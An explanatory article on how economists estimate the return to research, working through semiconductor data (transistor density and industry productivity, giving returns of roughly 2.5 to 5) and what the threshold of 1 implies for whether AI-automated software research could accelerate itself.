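# Research returns in the semiconductor industry and what they imply for AI software research

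## What the return to research measures and why the value 1 matters

Economists define the return to research, usually written r, as the number of times the level of a technology doubles for each doubling of the research effort behind it. If an industry doubles its research effort and its product becomes four times as good, the product has doubled twice, so r is 2.

The concept of a return to research, r, comes from growth economics, where theorists wanted to know whether a fixed number of scientists can keep living standards rising at a constant rate. Published estimates of r are well below 1 for most of the economy, but published figures for semiconductors, the outstanding exception, imply a value between about 2.5 and 5. This exception has attracted new interest now that AI systems do part of AI research, because a technology that carries out its own research can accelerate without outside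 help if its return is high enough. Writers on the subject call the extreme case a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. In the simplest version of the theory, this acceleration happens only if r is above 1.

### Ideas and effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, set out the accounting that later estimates mostly follow. They count an idea as a proportional improvement. A new seed that raises yields by 1% counts the same whether yields were 50 bushels before or 150, so a steady flow of ideas means steady exponential growth. Under this definition, a research field that adds the same absolute amount every year is slowing down. They admit that they chose the definition for convenience and that a more accurate title might have been *Is Exponential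 Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?*

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. They show that the wage is the right divisor even though laboratories also buy equipment and materials. Wages rise as technology does, so dividing growth by raw spending would make research appear less productive over time even in an economy where a constant number of people sustained constant growth. The method also handles differences in talent reasonably well. If the best people enter a field first and weaker ones follow, the newcomers earn less and so add less to measured research effort.

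Research productivity is a technology's growth rate divided by research effort. Bloom and colleagues found that it was falling almost everywhere they looked, including in chips, where the effort needed to keep up the usual pace of growth had risen 18-fold since 1971.

### The Jones law of motion

Charles Jones, one of the four economists behind that paper, had proposed in 1995 an equation that nearly every estimate of r now uses. In the notation of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, it reads:

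growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a given area of chip. I is the research effort at that moment. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the general pace and drops out of everything that follows.

β (beta) is how fast further proportional improvement gets harder as the technology advances. At β = 0 the level makes no difference, and a team that achieved 10% a year at the start still achieves 10% a year after any number of doublings. At β = 1 every doubling of A halves the growth that the same team can deliver. Anything above zero means that ideas are getting harder to find.

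λ (lambda) is how much faster progress becomes when more research is done at the same moment. At λ = 1, twice the researchers means twice the speed. At λ = 0.5, twice the researchers means only about 41% more speed, because people duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way.

Setting β = 0 and λ = 1 gives Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, in which a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth forever. Bloom and colleagues tested that hypothesis and rejected it.

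The return to research comes out of the equation in a few steps. Suppose that A and I each grow at a constant rate, a condition that economists call balanced growth. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, which can only happen if A^β grows exactly as fast as I^λ. The growth rate of a power is the exponent times the growth rate of the thing itself. Writing g_A and g_I for the growth rates of the technology and of the effort:

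β × g_A = λ × g_I, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

A technology that improves by 20% a year while its research effort grows by 8% a year has a return of 2.5. This means the technology doubles 2.5 times each time research effort doubles, because doubling time is inversely proportional to growth rate.

A technology also tends toward balanced growth if its research effort keeps growing at a constant rate. When A grows faster than its balanced rate, A^(−β) falls faster than I^λ rises, so growth slows. When A grows more slowly than that rate, the reverse happens and growth speeds up.

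Some writers define r slightly differently. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, counts software doublings per doubling of cumulative research, meaning all the work done so far. The law of motion connects the two definitions. With λ = 1, it makes the increase in A^β proportional to total research, so once A is far above its starting point, each doubling of that total multiplies A by 2^(1/β), or 2^r. When effort grows exponentially for long enough, its running total grows at the same rate as the effort itself.

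### What the ratio of growth rates leaves open

Dividing one growth rate by another is an easy way to estimate r, since it needs only two averages, but it depends heavily on the assumption of balanced growth. A field whose research effort has been flat for a decade will still have made some progress, so dividing by its zero growth in effort gives an infinite estimate, whatever the true return. Slow growth in effort also pushes the estimate up, but by less.

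Erdil and colleagues found that the ratio of growth rates was misleading for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. The number of tests that its developers ran grew by 23% a year and its efficiency grew by 55% a year, a ratio of about 2.4. When they fitted the full law of motion to the daily record of tests and the dated gains in efficiency, they got 0.83. The ratio was almost three times the fitted value, and above 1 rather than below it. They also show that the ratio becomes reliable when effort rises throughout and λ is large. This is a weaker requirement than exponential growth in both series, but nobody knows λ in advance.

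Even under perfect balanced growth, the data cannot separate β from λ. If A and I both grow exponentially, their logarithms are straight lines, and any pair of values with the right ratio fits equally well. A return of 5 could mean β = 0.2 with λ = 1, or β = 0.1 with λ = 0.5. Real series come close to this pattern. In Bloom and colleagues' data on the whole American economy, technology and research effort have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 annual observations provide about as much information as three would for telling the two parameters apart.

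Bloom and colleagues deal with this by setting λ = 1. They argue that dividing by the wage already corrects for the decline in average talent as a field hires more researchers, that a lower λ would change the size of the fall in research productivity but not reverse it, and that duplication should matter less when a field expands gradually than when it doubles in a year. They add that economists have not agreed on another value. These reasons are sensible for a study of industries that grew over decades, but the point about gradual expansion applies poorly to AI research, where automation could multiply the effort within months.

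### Two meanings of "diminishing returns"

"Diminishing returns" can mean that ideas are getting harder to find (β above 0) or that returns are too weak for a technology to drive its own acceleration (r below 1). A good deal of confusion about chips and AI comes from conflating the two. Ideas can be getting harder to find in a field where r is still well above 1.

If β = 0.2 and λ = 1, then after one doubling of the technology, the same team makes progress at 87% of its earlier pace, and maintaining that earlier pace takes about 15% more researchers. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, it takes four times the original team. Ideas are getting harder to find, and research productivity keeps falling as the work continues. Yet r is 1/0.2, or 5, so every doubling of effort eventually produces five doublings of the technology.

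Falling research productivity is a poor guide to r. If a technology grows at a constant rate, its research productivity is that rate divided by effort, so it falls exactly as fast as effort rises. Suppose two industries each multiply their research effort by ten over the same forty years, and one improves steadily by 30% a year while the other improves by 1%. Research productivity falls tenfold in both, but their returns differ by a factor of thirty. Bloom and colleagues similarly suggest that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so steeply because research effort there grew so much.

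Technology can still grow steadily when the return is below 1, but research effort has to grow faster than the technology does. An economy can sustain this for a very long time if someone keeps paying for more researchers.

### The threshold when the technology does the research

When a technology can do its own research, improving it can also increase the amount of research done. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. Its research reduces the compute needed to run it, so the same hardware can run more copies, which write more papers.

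Suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, the next takes 6 and the one after that 18. If one copy finishes the first doubling in two months, two copies need three months for the second, and four copies need four and a half months for the third. Now suppose that each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, so the second takes 3. Two copies finish it in a month and a half, every later doubling is quicker still, and simple extrapolation puts efficiency at infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the work required for a doubling grows by more than the workforce, which doubles each time.

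The algebra is short. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article from a research institute that tracks AI progress, takes A to be the amount of research work that a unit of computing power can deliver. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute c, research effort is c × A. Put that in place of I in the law of motion:

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

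If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up as A rises. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down. If the two are equal, A grows exponentially at a constant rate.

At each stage of a new doubling, A is twice what it was at the same stage of the previous one, so its growth rate is 2^(λ − β) times as high and the doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. Since β = λ/r, the length of each doubling relative to the last is:

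2^(λ × (1/r − 1))

The table shows this calculation for λ = 1. The number of AI researchers doubles with each doubling of A, so progress accelerates when the value in the third column is below 2.

| Return r | β | Effort needed to keep the same pace after one doubling of A | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 2.69 times | 35% longer | about 100 days |
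| 1 | 1 | 2 times | the same | a month |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.32 times | about 66% as long | about 6 days |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.15 times | about 57% as long | about 3 days |

Returns of 2.5 and 5 have surprisingly similar effects here. With λ = 1, each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before, however high the return, because even with β at zero the growth rate rises only as fast as the workforce. If the first doubling takes a month, the doubling times shrink towards zero and the equation reaches infinity after about 2.9 months at r = 2.5 and about 2.3 months at r = 5. For this purpose, the dispute over whether chips had a return of 2.5 or 5 matters much less than whether software's return is above or below 1.

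λ changes the speed but not the direction. With r = 5 and λ = 0.5, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last instead of 57%. Anyone who wants to know whether a loop accelerates needs only r, which growth rates can reveal if growth is balanced. Anyone who wants to know how violently it accelerates needs λ as well, and growth rates alone do not supply it.

The infinity is an artefact, since Forethought expects r to fall as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far off those are. When r is below 1, progress slows but continues. In Forethought's example with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before the slowdown becomes pronounced.

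### How semiconductors can fail one test and pass the other

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that a self-sustaining acceleration requires the elasticity of new ideas to existing ideas to be above 1, and that in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1. This seems to contradict a high return to research in chips.

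An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The elasticity here measures how the absolute amount added to A per year changes with A, with the number of researchers held fixed. In the law of motion, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β). The absolute amount added is the growth rate times A, so it is proportional to A^(1 − β), and the elasticity is 1 − β.

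So an elasticity below 1 means that β is above 0, which is the first meaning of diminishing returns. The field with β = 0.2 has diminishing returns in this sense, because its elasticity is 0.8, but its return is still 5. Cunningham and colleagues are right that this field will slow down with a fixed number of human researchers, but that is not evidence against a high return.

Their condition for AI adds a second term for the feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which then do more research. In the fully automated case above, where effort is proportional to A, this loop adds λ, so the total elasticity becomes 1 − β + λ. This exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which is the same condition as r > 1.

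Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange their condition to cover partial automation: the return to research multiplied by the strength of the loop must exceed 1. The strength of the loop is the percentage rise in research effort that follows from a 1% rise in the efficiency of the algorithms. It equals 1 under full automation on fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate today's value at just under 0.6, though they consider the survey answer from Anthropic engineers behind this estimate very likely too high. At that value, AI research would need a return of about 1.7 or more to sustain its own acceleration.

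### Where the threshold applies

Whether the return is above or below 1 matters only if the improved technology itself supplies research effort. Better seeds do not breed new varieties, and denser chips do not replace semiconductor engineers. Chips could have a return well above 1 for decades without runaway progress, because research effort grew only as fast as firms were willing to fund it.

The value of r also depends on the unit used to measure progress. Transistor density rises with the square of the reduction in a transistor's width, so the same history gives a return twice as high for density as for width. Both figures are valid, but the cut-off at 1 assumes that A is measured in units of research work, so that doubling A doubles research effort. This is a strong assumption for AI software, and Epoch AI points out that it fails to the extent that progress also depends on experiments,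 which need their own compute.

The cut-off also falls if other inputs grow along with the technology. Erdil and colleagues model an economy in which machines do the research and part of all output goes into building more machines. Growth there accelerates when r plus α exceeds 1, where α is the percentage rise in output that follows from a 1% rise in the stock of machines. If α were a third, a return of just over two thirds would be enough. Acceleration therefore requires a higher return when compute is fixed, and a software return somewhat below 1 would not rule it out if the stock of chips were also growing.

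## Transistor density from 1971 to 2014: a return of about 5

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer's central processor doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues made it their leading example of ideas getting harder to find. They put β for chips at 0.2. They did not report the return, r, but with λ set to 1 it is 1/β, or 5.

### Two years per doubling

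Bloom and colleagues measured progress by transistor count, rather than by computing per watt or the cost of information technology, because transistor count is the original and most famous form of Moore's law. They treated the count as a measure of chip density. It has followed a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale since 1971, so they assumed a constant growth rate instead of measuring growth year by year.

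Doubling every two years is a growth rate of 35% a year, compounded continuously. The rate is the natural logarithm of 2, divided by two years, or 0.347, and it raises the transistor count by about 41% from one year to the next. Over twenty years, this growth multiplies the count by 1,024, while adding 35% once a year would multiply it by only about 404.

They knew of claims that Moore's law was slowing, and remarked that "there always seems to be such discussion!" A slowdown would have strengthened their case that research productivity was falling, but it would lower r, because the same research effort would have produced fewer doublings of density.

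### The research of 41 companies

To measure research input, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment from around the world. The firms include Intel, Fairchild, National Semiconductor, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung. Most of the figures come from Compustat, a database of the accounts of listed companies, and they filled some gaps from annual reports.

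Many of these companies also did research unrelated to chips. Motorola made televisions, for example, and Texas Instruments made calculators. Bloom, Jones and colleagues used patents to divide up the budgets, as described in the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019). They calculated the share of each firm's US patents that were in the semiconductor class, smoothed it over time, and counted that share of the firm's research spending as spending on chips.

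They applied this rule in two ways. The "broad" version counts all research by specialists such as Intel and Fairchild and applies the patent share only to conglomerates such as IBM, AT&T and Toshiba. The "narrow" version applies it to every firm. The choice matters a lot for Intel, whose semiconductor patents fell from 75% of its total in 1970 to 8% in 2010. The baseline series appears to use the broad version.

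The last step is to divide each year's spending by the skilled wage to get an effective number of researchers. The wage used is the average income of American men with at least four years of college. According to Nintil, a blog that reworked the published data, research spending by the chip manufacturer TSMC and the industry's equipment suppliers rose more than 15-fold between 1995 and 2015. The college wage nearly doubled over the same years, from $48,450 to $92,898, so the effective number of researchers rose only about 8-fold.

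### From an 18-fold increase to a return of 5

Bloom and colleagues found that research effort in semiconductors rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Over those 43 years, at one doubling every two years, density doubled 21.5 times, roughly a three-million-fold increase. An 18-fold increase in effort amounts to 4.17 doublings, since 2^4.17 is about 18. Therefore:

r = 21.5 / 4.17 ≈ 5.2

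β = 1 / 5.2 ≈ 0.19, with λ = 1

The annual rates give nearly the same answer, 35/6.8, or about 5.1. Bloom and colleagues rounded 6.8 to 7 and got a β of 7/35, or 0.2. The industry's research effort doubled about every ten years, and density doubled about five times in each of those periods.

The return of about 5 is measured per doubling of annual research effort. Forethought's definition uses doublings of all the research done so far, so the result also depends on how much was done before 1971. If the count starts in 1958, when Jack Kilby built the first integrated circuit, and effort grew at the same rate throughout, total research rises about 30-fold from 1971 to 2014 and r falls to about 4.4.

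### Why productivity fell 18-fold with a return this high

Bloom and colleagues concluded from the same numbers that research productivity had fallen 18-fold. They treated the growth of density as constant, and keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The abstract of their paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, cites this rise in researchers.

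The 18-fold fall in research productivity compares a researcher in 2014 with one in 1971. The return also accounts for how much the technology improved in between. Density doubled 21.5 times, so research productivity fell by about 13% with each doubling. That is a mild decline, and the total is large only because there were so many doublings. In the American economy as a whole, research productivity fell by 5.3% a year, not much more slowly than in chips, but technology grew by only about 1.5% a year, which puts the return far below 1.

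Some critics reject even the claim that productivity fell. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), point out that the result depends on what each idea is assumed to do. If an idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, researchers became 18 times less productive. If it instead adds a fixed number of transistors, they became about 64,000 times more productive, because the count was rising more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971.

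Bloom and colleagues answered that ideas have no natural unit and said they study exponential growth because it underlies rising living standards. This is a reasonable defence of their question. The dispute doesn't affect r, because r compares doublings of density with doublings of effort and doesn't require a definition of an idea.

### Other ways of counting the research

Bloom and colleagues also published five alternative input series. In two of them, they halved the weight of the conglomerates and of newer firms such as Micron and SK Hynix, reasoning that much of these companies' chip research went into memory or into chips for televisions and cars. The table compares each series with the same 21.5 doublings of density. The increases and growth rates are the published figures, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

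| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Doublings of effort | Return r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Narrow, conglomerates and memory firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Broad, conglomerates and memory firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Intel alone (narrow) | 347-fold | 13.6% | 8.4 | 2.5 |
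| Intel and AMD (narrow) | 352-fold | 13.6% | 8.5 | 2.5 |

The calculation uses the logarithm of effort, so large differences in the estimated growth of effort produce smaller differences in r. The industry-wide series differ by more than a factor of three in the growth of effort, but the returns range only from 4.6 to 7.2. All the returns, including the two from single firms, are well above 1.

Halving the weight of the conglomerates and memory firms makes measured research effort grow faster. These firms must have done a larger share of the industry's research in 1971 than in 2014, so discounting them shrinks the starting figure by a larger proportion than the final one.

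### Missing research from the early years

The same effect caused a much larger error in an early draft. In January 2017, Bloom and colleagues reported that research effort had risen 78-fold since 1971, with alternative estimates from 25-fold to 1,382-fold. The 78-fold rise gives a return of 3.4. They left out the semiconductor research of AT&T, IBM, Toshiba and about a dozen other large companies because they did not yet have the patent data to separate it from the companies' other work. Unni Pillai, the economist who had helped them build the series, had warned them that omitting firms such as AT&T and IBM might slightly overstate the growth of research.

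Adding the missing companies reduced the estimated increase in research effort from 78-fold to 18-fold and raised the return from 3.4 to 5.2. Intel's share of semiconductor research in 1971 fell from 2.7% in the draft to 0.4% in the later version. If the figure for Intel's own spending that year stayed the same, the estimate of the whole industry's research effort in 1971 must have grown about sevenfold, while the estimate for 2014 grew by only about 60%.

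Undercounting early research therefore makes the return look too low. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that such undercounting could mislead them, and said they had taken care to include firms that are no longer household names. Some early research may still be missing, since company accounts do not cover work in universities and government laboratories. If the true effort in 1971 was twice their estimate, and the figure for 2014 is right, effort rose only 9-fold and r is 6.8. Undercounting research at the end of the period makes the return look too high. If the true effort in 2014 was twice the estimate, effort rose 36-fold and r is 4.2.

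When equipment makers are excluded, the increase in the draft's main series falls from 78-fold to 25-fold and the return rises from 3.4 to 4.6. Their research must therefore have grown faster than that of the chip makers. Leaving it out would overstate the return, because building the machines that print transistors is part of the effort to make transistors smaller.

### Intel's weight in the total

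Nintil observes that Intel spends far more on research than any other company in the data and asks whether Intel accounts for the result. Intel may have become worse at finding ideas, rather than ideas becoming harder to find. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold, while that of its rival AMD rose 2.4-fold. On a standard test of processor speed, AMD's chips then improved about sixfold from 2016 to 2020, while Intel's improved 1.5-fold. Nintil concedes that AMD may have benefited from what Intel had already worked out. AMD also relies on TSMC to make its chips, so much of the research behind them does not appear in AMD's accounts.

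A rough calculation suggests that Intel affects r less than its size implies. The 2017 draft counted all of Intel's research and found a 1,265-fold increase. Combined with the later estimate that Intel had a 0.4% share in 1971, this increase would give Intel about 28% of the baseline total in 2014. Without Intel, research effort rises about 13-fold instead of 18-fold, and r increases from 5.2 to about 5.8. If Intel's spending was unusually wasteful, including it makes r somewhat lower than a better-run industry would have achieved.

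Counting only Intel's research spending gives a return of 2.5. This is close to the return implied by Bloom and colleagues' separate data on the chip industry's productivity, but the similarity is a coincidence. Intel was three years old in 1971, and its research grew several hundredfold largely because it went from a start-up to the leading firm in its market. A ratio based on its spending alone therefore compares the whole industry's progress with one company's growth. Intel also relied on materials and manufacturing equipment that other firms developed to stay on schedule, according to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel.

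Nintil's recount of TSMC and the equipment suppliers has a similar weakness. Nintil chose these companies because they make chips without designing them, which should isolate research on fitting more transistors into less space. Their effort rose 8.1-fold, close to the 8-fold increase in the narrow series, and Nintil concluded that Bloom and colleagues' result stands. But Nintil's increase took place over 20 years, compared with 43 for the narrow series. Density doubled ten times in those 20 years, so the recount gives a return of about 3.3, less than half the narrow figure of 7.2. Some of the growth in TSMC's research probably reflects work that moved there from companies such as AMD, so 3.3 is likely too low for the industry as a whole.

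### Research that never raised density

Nintil also questions whether all the companies belong in the series, since Broadcom and Analog Devices may never have put a chip on the Moore's law chart. Removing a firm raises the estimated return if its research grew faster than the rest of the industry's and lowers it if its research grew more slowly. Broadcom did not exist in 1971, so including its research increases the measured growth of effort, and removing it would raise the return.

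Guzey and colleagues extend this argument to research inside the firms that do belong. They set out four adjustments:

- The narrow series removes research outside semiconductors, which cuts the increase in effort from 18-fold to 8-fold. The return becomes 7.2.
- Much semiconductor research now goes into solar cells, sensors and other devices that have nothing to do with processors. If this halves the relevant share, effort rose 4-fold and the return is about 10.8.
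- The best engineers may have left for software. If the typical chip researcher is now a quarter as productive as in the 1970s, effective effort did not rise at all.
- Large old companies may make their researchers half as productive as before. Effective effort then fell by half while density kept growing.

The ratio of growth rates is infinite after the third adjustment and negative after the fourth, so neither is a usable estimate of r. The adjustments end with the number of researchers needed to double the transistor count staying constant, which Guzey and colleagues themselves call implausible. They offer the exercise to show that the 18-fold figure is fragile.

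Bloom and colleagues replied by asking whether anyone believes that the same effective number of equally able researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005. That is a good answer to the claim that effort did not rise, but it does little to settle whether effort rose 4-fold or 18-fold, and the return depends on the size of the increase. All four adjustments raise r, so a critic who argues that chip ideas did not get much harder to find is also arguing for a return above 5.

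The narrow series is the best supported of the four adjustments because it rests on data. It also fits the output measure better in one respect, since designing a processor's logic does not make its transistors smaller. But it assumes that a firm's research spending divides in the same proportions as its patents, and some kinds of research produce far more patents per dollar than others. Intel's 8% in 2010 could therefore seriously underestimate the research that went into density, in which case the narrow return of 7.2 is too high.

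### Whether wages measure talent

Dividing by wages corrects for falling talent only if pay follows ability, and Guzey and colleagues argue that it barely does. Steve Wozniak, who went on to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, when the average man with a college degree earned $20,516. A company that lost someone like him could hire an ordinary engineer for almost the same money, and its measured research effort would hardly change. If the chip industry lost many of its best people, its effective effort grew by less than 18-fold and the true return is higher than 5. Nintil thinks the problem is smaller in this industry than in universities, because competition should force companies to pay researchers roughly what they are worth.

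Bloom and colleagues point out another weakness in the wage series. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so the average graduate's pay rises more slowly than the pay of someone of constant ability. Dividing by a wage that grows too slowly overstates the growth of effort. In their appendix, they add one percentage point a year to wage growth and, in a separate test, divide by the country's income per person instead of the wage. These changes lower the growth of effort from 6.8% a year to 5.8% and 5.6%, and raise the return to 6.0 and 6.2, respectively. They report a β of 0.2 in all three cases because they round to one decimal place.

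### The transistor count and chip area

Bloom and colleagues refer to transistor density, but they count transistors per processor. A processor can hold more transistors because the transistors are smaller or because the chip is larger, and only smaller transistors increase density. If processors grew in area, the return for density itself is below 5. For instance, a tenfold increase in area would account for 3.3 of the 21.5 doublings and lower r to about 4.4.

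Assuming a steady two-year doubling introduces a smaller uncertainty. Guzey and colleagues report that the transistor count was rising about 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. If the percentage growth rate was constant, the count itself grew by the same factor, which is 20.1 doublings. With an 18-fold increase in effort, this gives a return of 4.8.

### Research done in other fields

Chip makers also drew on research that no semiconductor company paid for. Bloom and colleagues give the example of a materials science discovery that happens to improve computer chips. Such spillovers did not worry them, because outside help makes chip researchers look more productive, and they were trying to show that productivity had declined. Spillovers would exaggerate the decline only if they had been greater at the start of the period than at the end, and Bloom and colleagues knew of no evidence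 for that.

Leaving out outside research matters more for r, because dividing the growth of density by the growth of the industry's own research attributes all the progress to that research. Suppose that the pace of progress depends on chip research with an exponent of 0.75 and on outside research with an exponent of 0.25, so that doubling both doubles the pace. Suppose also that outside research grew by 4.3% a year, the average Bloom and colleagues found for all American research since the 1930s. Weighted by these exponents, the two inputs together grew by about 6.2% a year. Doubling both would eventually produce 5.6 doublings of density, while doubling the chip industry's research alone would produce 4.2.

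## Productivity of the chip industry: a return of about 2.5

The lower end of the range for chips comes from measuring progress by the industry's total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour, capital and materials. Bloom and colleagues added this estimate after their 2017 working paper. On this measure, chips improved by roughly 14% a year instead of 35%, and the return is about 2.5 instead of 5.

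### Output per unit of input

The productivity figures come from the NBER-CES Manufacturing Industry Database, which has annual data on American factories by industry. Bloom and colleagues used the series for "semiconductor and related device manufacturing" from 1975 to 2011. Productivity growth in this database is the growth of real output minus the growth of five inputs (capital, energy, other materials, production workers and other staff), each weighted by its share of costs.

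Real output is revenue divided by a price index, so when prices fall fast, measured productivity growth depends heavily on the index. Suppose that, at continuously compounded rates, revenue grows by 10% in a year while the price of a chip of given quality falls by 20%. Real output has then grown by 30%. If combined inputs grew by 16%, productivity grew by 14%. If the price index had stayed flat, measured productivity would have fallen by 6%.

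Measured productivity also swings from year to year as factories move between shortages and idle capacity. Bloom and colleagues used a statistical filter to separate the trend from these swings. They compared each year's productivity growth with research effort five years earlier, to allow time for new processes to reach the factory. This delay makes little difference to r if effort grows steadily, because it shifts the effort series without changing its growth rate.

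### Where the 2.5 comes from

With λ set to 1, the law of motion makes research productivity proportional to A^(−β). Research productivity therefore falls each year by β times the growth rate of A, which gives:

β = annual fall in research productivity / annual growth rate of A

In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues replace the ordinary wage series with the same two alternatives they use for density. Research productivity in the chip industry fell by 4.6% a year with the extra percentage point of wage growth, and by 4.4% with income per person. They report a β of 0.3 in both cases. Removing the extra percentage point gives a fall of 5.6% a year for the ordinary wage series.

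Both 4.6% and 4.4% give a β that rounds to 0.3, so the growth rate must be between about 13% and 18% a year. For the ordinary wage series, β is then between 0.32 and 0.43, and r is between 2.3 and 3.1. The familiar return of 2.5 comes from a β of 0.4, which corresponds to growth of 14% a year. The table uses that growth rate for all three productivity estimates.

| Measure of progress | Period | Growth per year | Fall in research productivity per year | β | Return r |
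|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor count | 1971–2014 | 35% | 6.8% | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| Industry productivity | 1975–2011 | about 14% | 5.6% | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Industry productivity, faster wage growth | 1975–2011 | about 14% | 4.6% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Industry productivity, income per person instead of wages | 1975–2011 | about 14% | 4.4% | 0.31 | 3.2 |

This method doesn't require balanced growth, unlike the ratio of the two growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues write out the general case, which in the notation used here is:

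annual change in log(g_A) = λ × g_I − β × g_A

Under balanced growth the left side is zero. When growth is accelerating, the left side is positive and the ratio g_A/g_I is lower than r. This may be true of chips. If research effort grew by 6.8% a year, as in the density estimate, while research productivity fell by only 5.6%, the industry's productivity growth must have been about 1.5 times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. The ratio g_A/g_I would then be 14/6.8, or 2.1.

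Both calculations depend on the assumption that research effort drove the growth. Erdil and colleagues argue that Bloom and colleagues' data don't support this assumption for the American economy, and that a similar criticism applies to the individual industries. Anyone who rejects the law of motion has little reason to trust a precise figure such as 2.5.

### Why density grew faster than productivity

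Productivity growth of 14% a year from 1975 to 2011 amounts to about seven doublings, or a 150-fold improvement. Density doubled 18 times in those years, a more than 250,000-fold improvement. Both figures can be right, because density is an engineering quantity that doesn't measure what a chip costs to make or what it is worth to a buyer.

If a factory fits twice as many transistors on a chip by using machines that cost twice as much, density doubles but productivity rises by less, because the extra capital is subtracted from the gain. A processor with twice the transistors also rarely does twice the useful work, and a price index that adjusts for quality should count only the improvement in what the chip does.

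The two measures also cover different products. Transistor count tracks leading processors, while the industry accounts include memory, sensors and other devices that may have progressed more slowly. The accounts cover only factories in the United States, but the research series covers companies from around the world. Some of that research improved chips made in Taiwan or South Korea, which are not in the American output figures.

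A further difficulty is whether to count research by the makers of the machines that print chips, which are a separate industry. If the price index for these machines fully reflects their quality, a better machine counts as more capital. Its benefit then appears as input growth rather than productivity growth in chip making, and the equipment makers' research doesn't belong in the estimate. If the price index misses some of the improvement, part of the equipment makers' progress appears as productivity growth in the chip factories, and their research should count. Bloom and colleagues ran the calculation both ways. Equipment research grew faster than the chip makers' own, so including it should lower r.

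### The dispute over chip prices

Official US statisticians have traditionally measured chip prices with matched models. They compare each chip's price with its own price in the previous period, so quality can't change between the two observations. The method captures the benefit of a new chip only if the price of the old one adjusts.

Suppose a processor sells for $300 and its maker introduces one that is 40% faster at the same price. If the maker cuts the old processor to $214, so that both offer the same performance per dollar, the matched-model index falls by 29%. If the old processor stays at $300 until the maker withdraws it, the index doesn't fall at all, though buyers now get 40% more performance for their money.

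Intel's pricing moved toward the second pattern during the 2000s. In *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2015) built a hedonic index for microprocessors, which estimates how price depends on a chip's characteristics to track the price of constant quality. Their index stayed close to the official producer price index until 2004 and then fell faster. From 2008 to 2013 it fell by 43% a year, while the official index fell by 8% a year. In the 2017 version of the paper, they attribute the gap to Intel's posted prices, which had begun to change much less over each chip's life.

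If the productivity data contain the same error, correcting it would raise r. The gap between a 43% fall and an 8% fall is about 48 percentage points a year when compounded continuously. Microprocessors made up about half of American chip shipments, so the error for the whole industry would be about 24 points a year if the other price indexes were right. Over the three years from 2008 to 2011, the correction would add roughly one doubling of output to the seven already in the productivity series. This would raise average growth from 14% to 16% a year and r from 2.5 to about 2.9.

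The correction could matter more than this because it falls at the end of the period. Faster growth in the last years also means that research productivity fell less. If the correction doubled the smoothed growth rate for 2011, the annual fall in research productivity would shrink from 5.6% to 3.7%, and r would rise above 4. This is only an illustration, since the smoothing would spread the correction over earlier years, but it shows how much the estimate of 2.5 depends on a few years of price data.

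Chip prices also may not have fallen quite so fast. Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*, a press notice about the 2015 paper, quotes a puzzle that Byrne and colleagues raised. Computers depend on microprocessors for their performance, yet official computer prices were falling slowly by historical standards. Byrne and colleagues thought the computer indexes might be wrong too. If those indexes were right, the hedonic index may count chip improvements that did little for computer users.

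Prices can also fall for reasons other than better technology. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?*, a paper on the microprocessor market, raises the possibility that changes in Intel's profit margins contributed to the steep price declines of the preceding decade. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel also advise caution in inferring the pace of technological progress from chip prices, even over moderately long periods.

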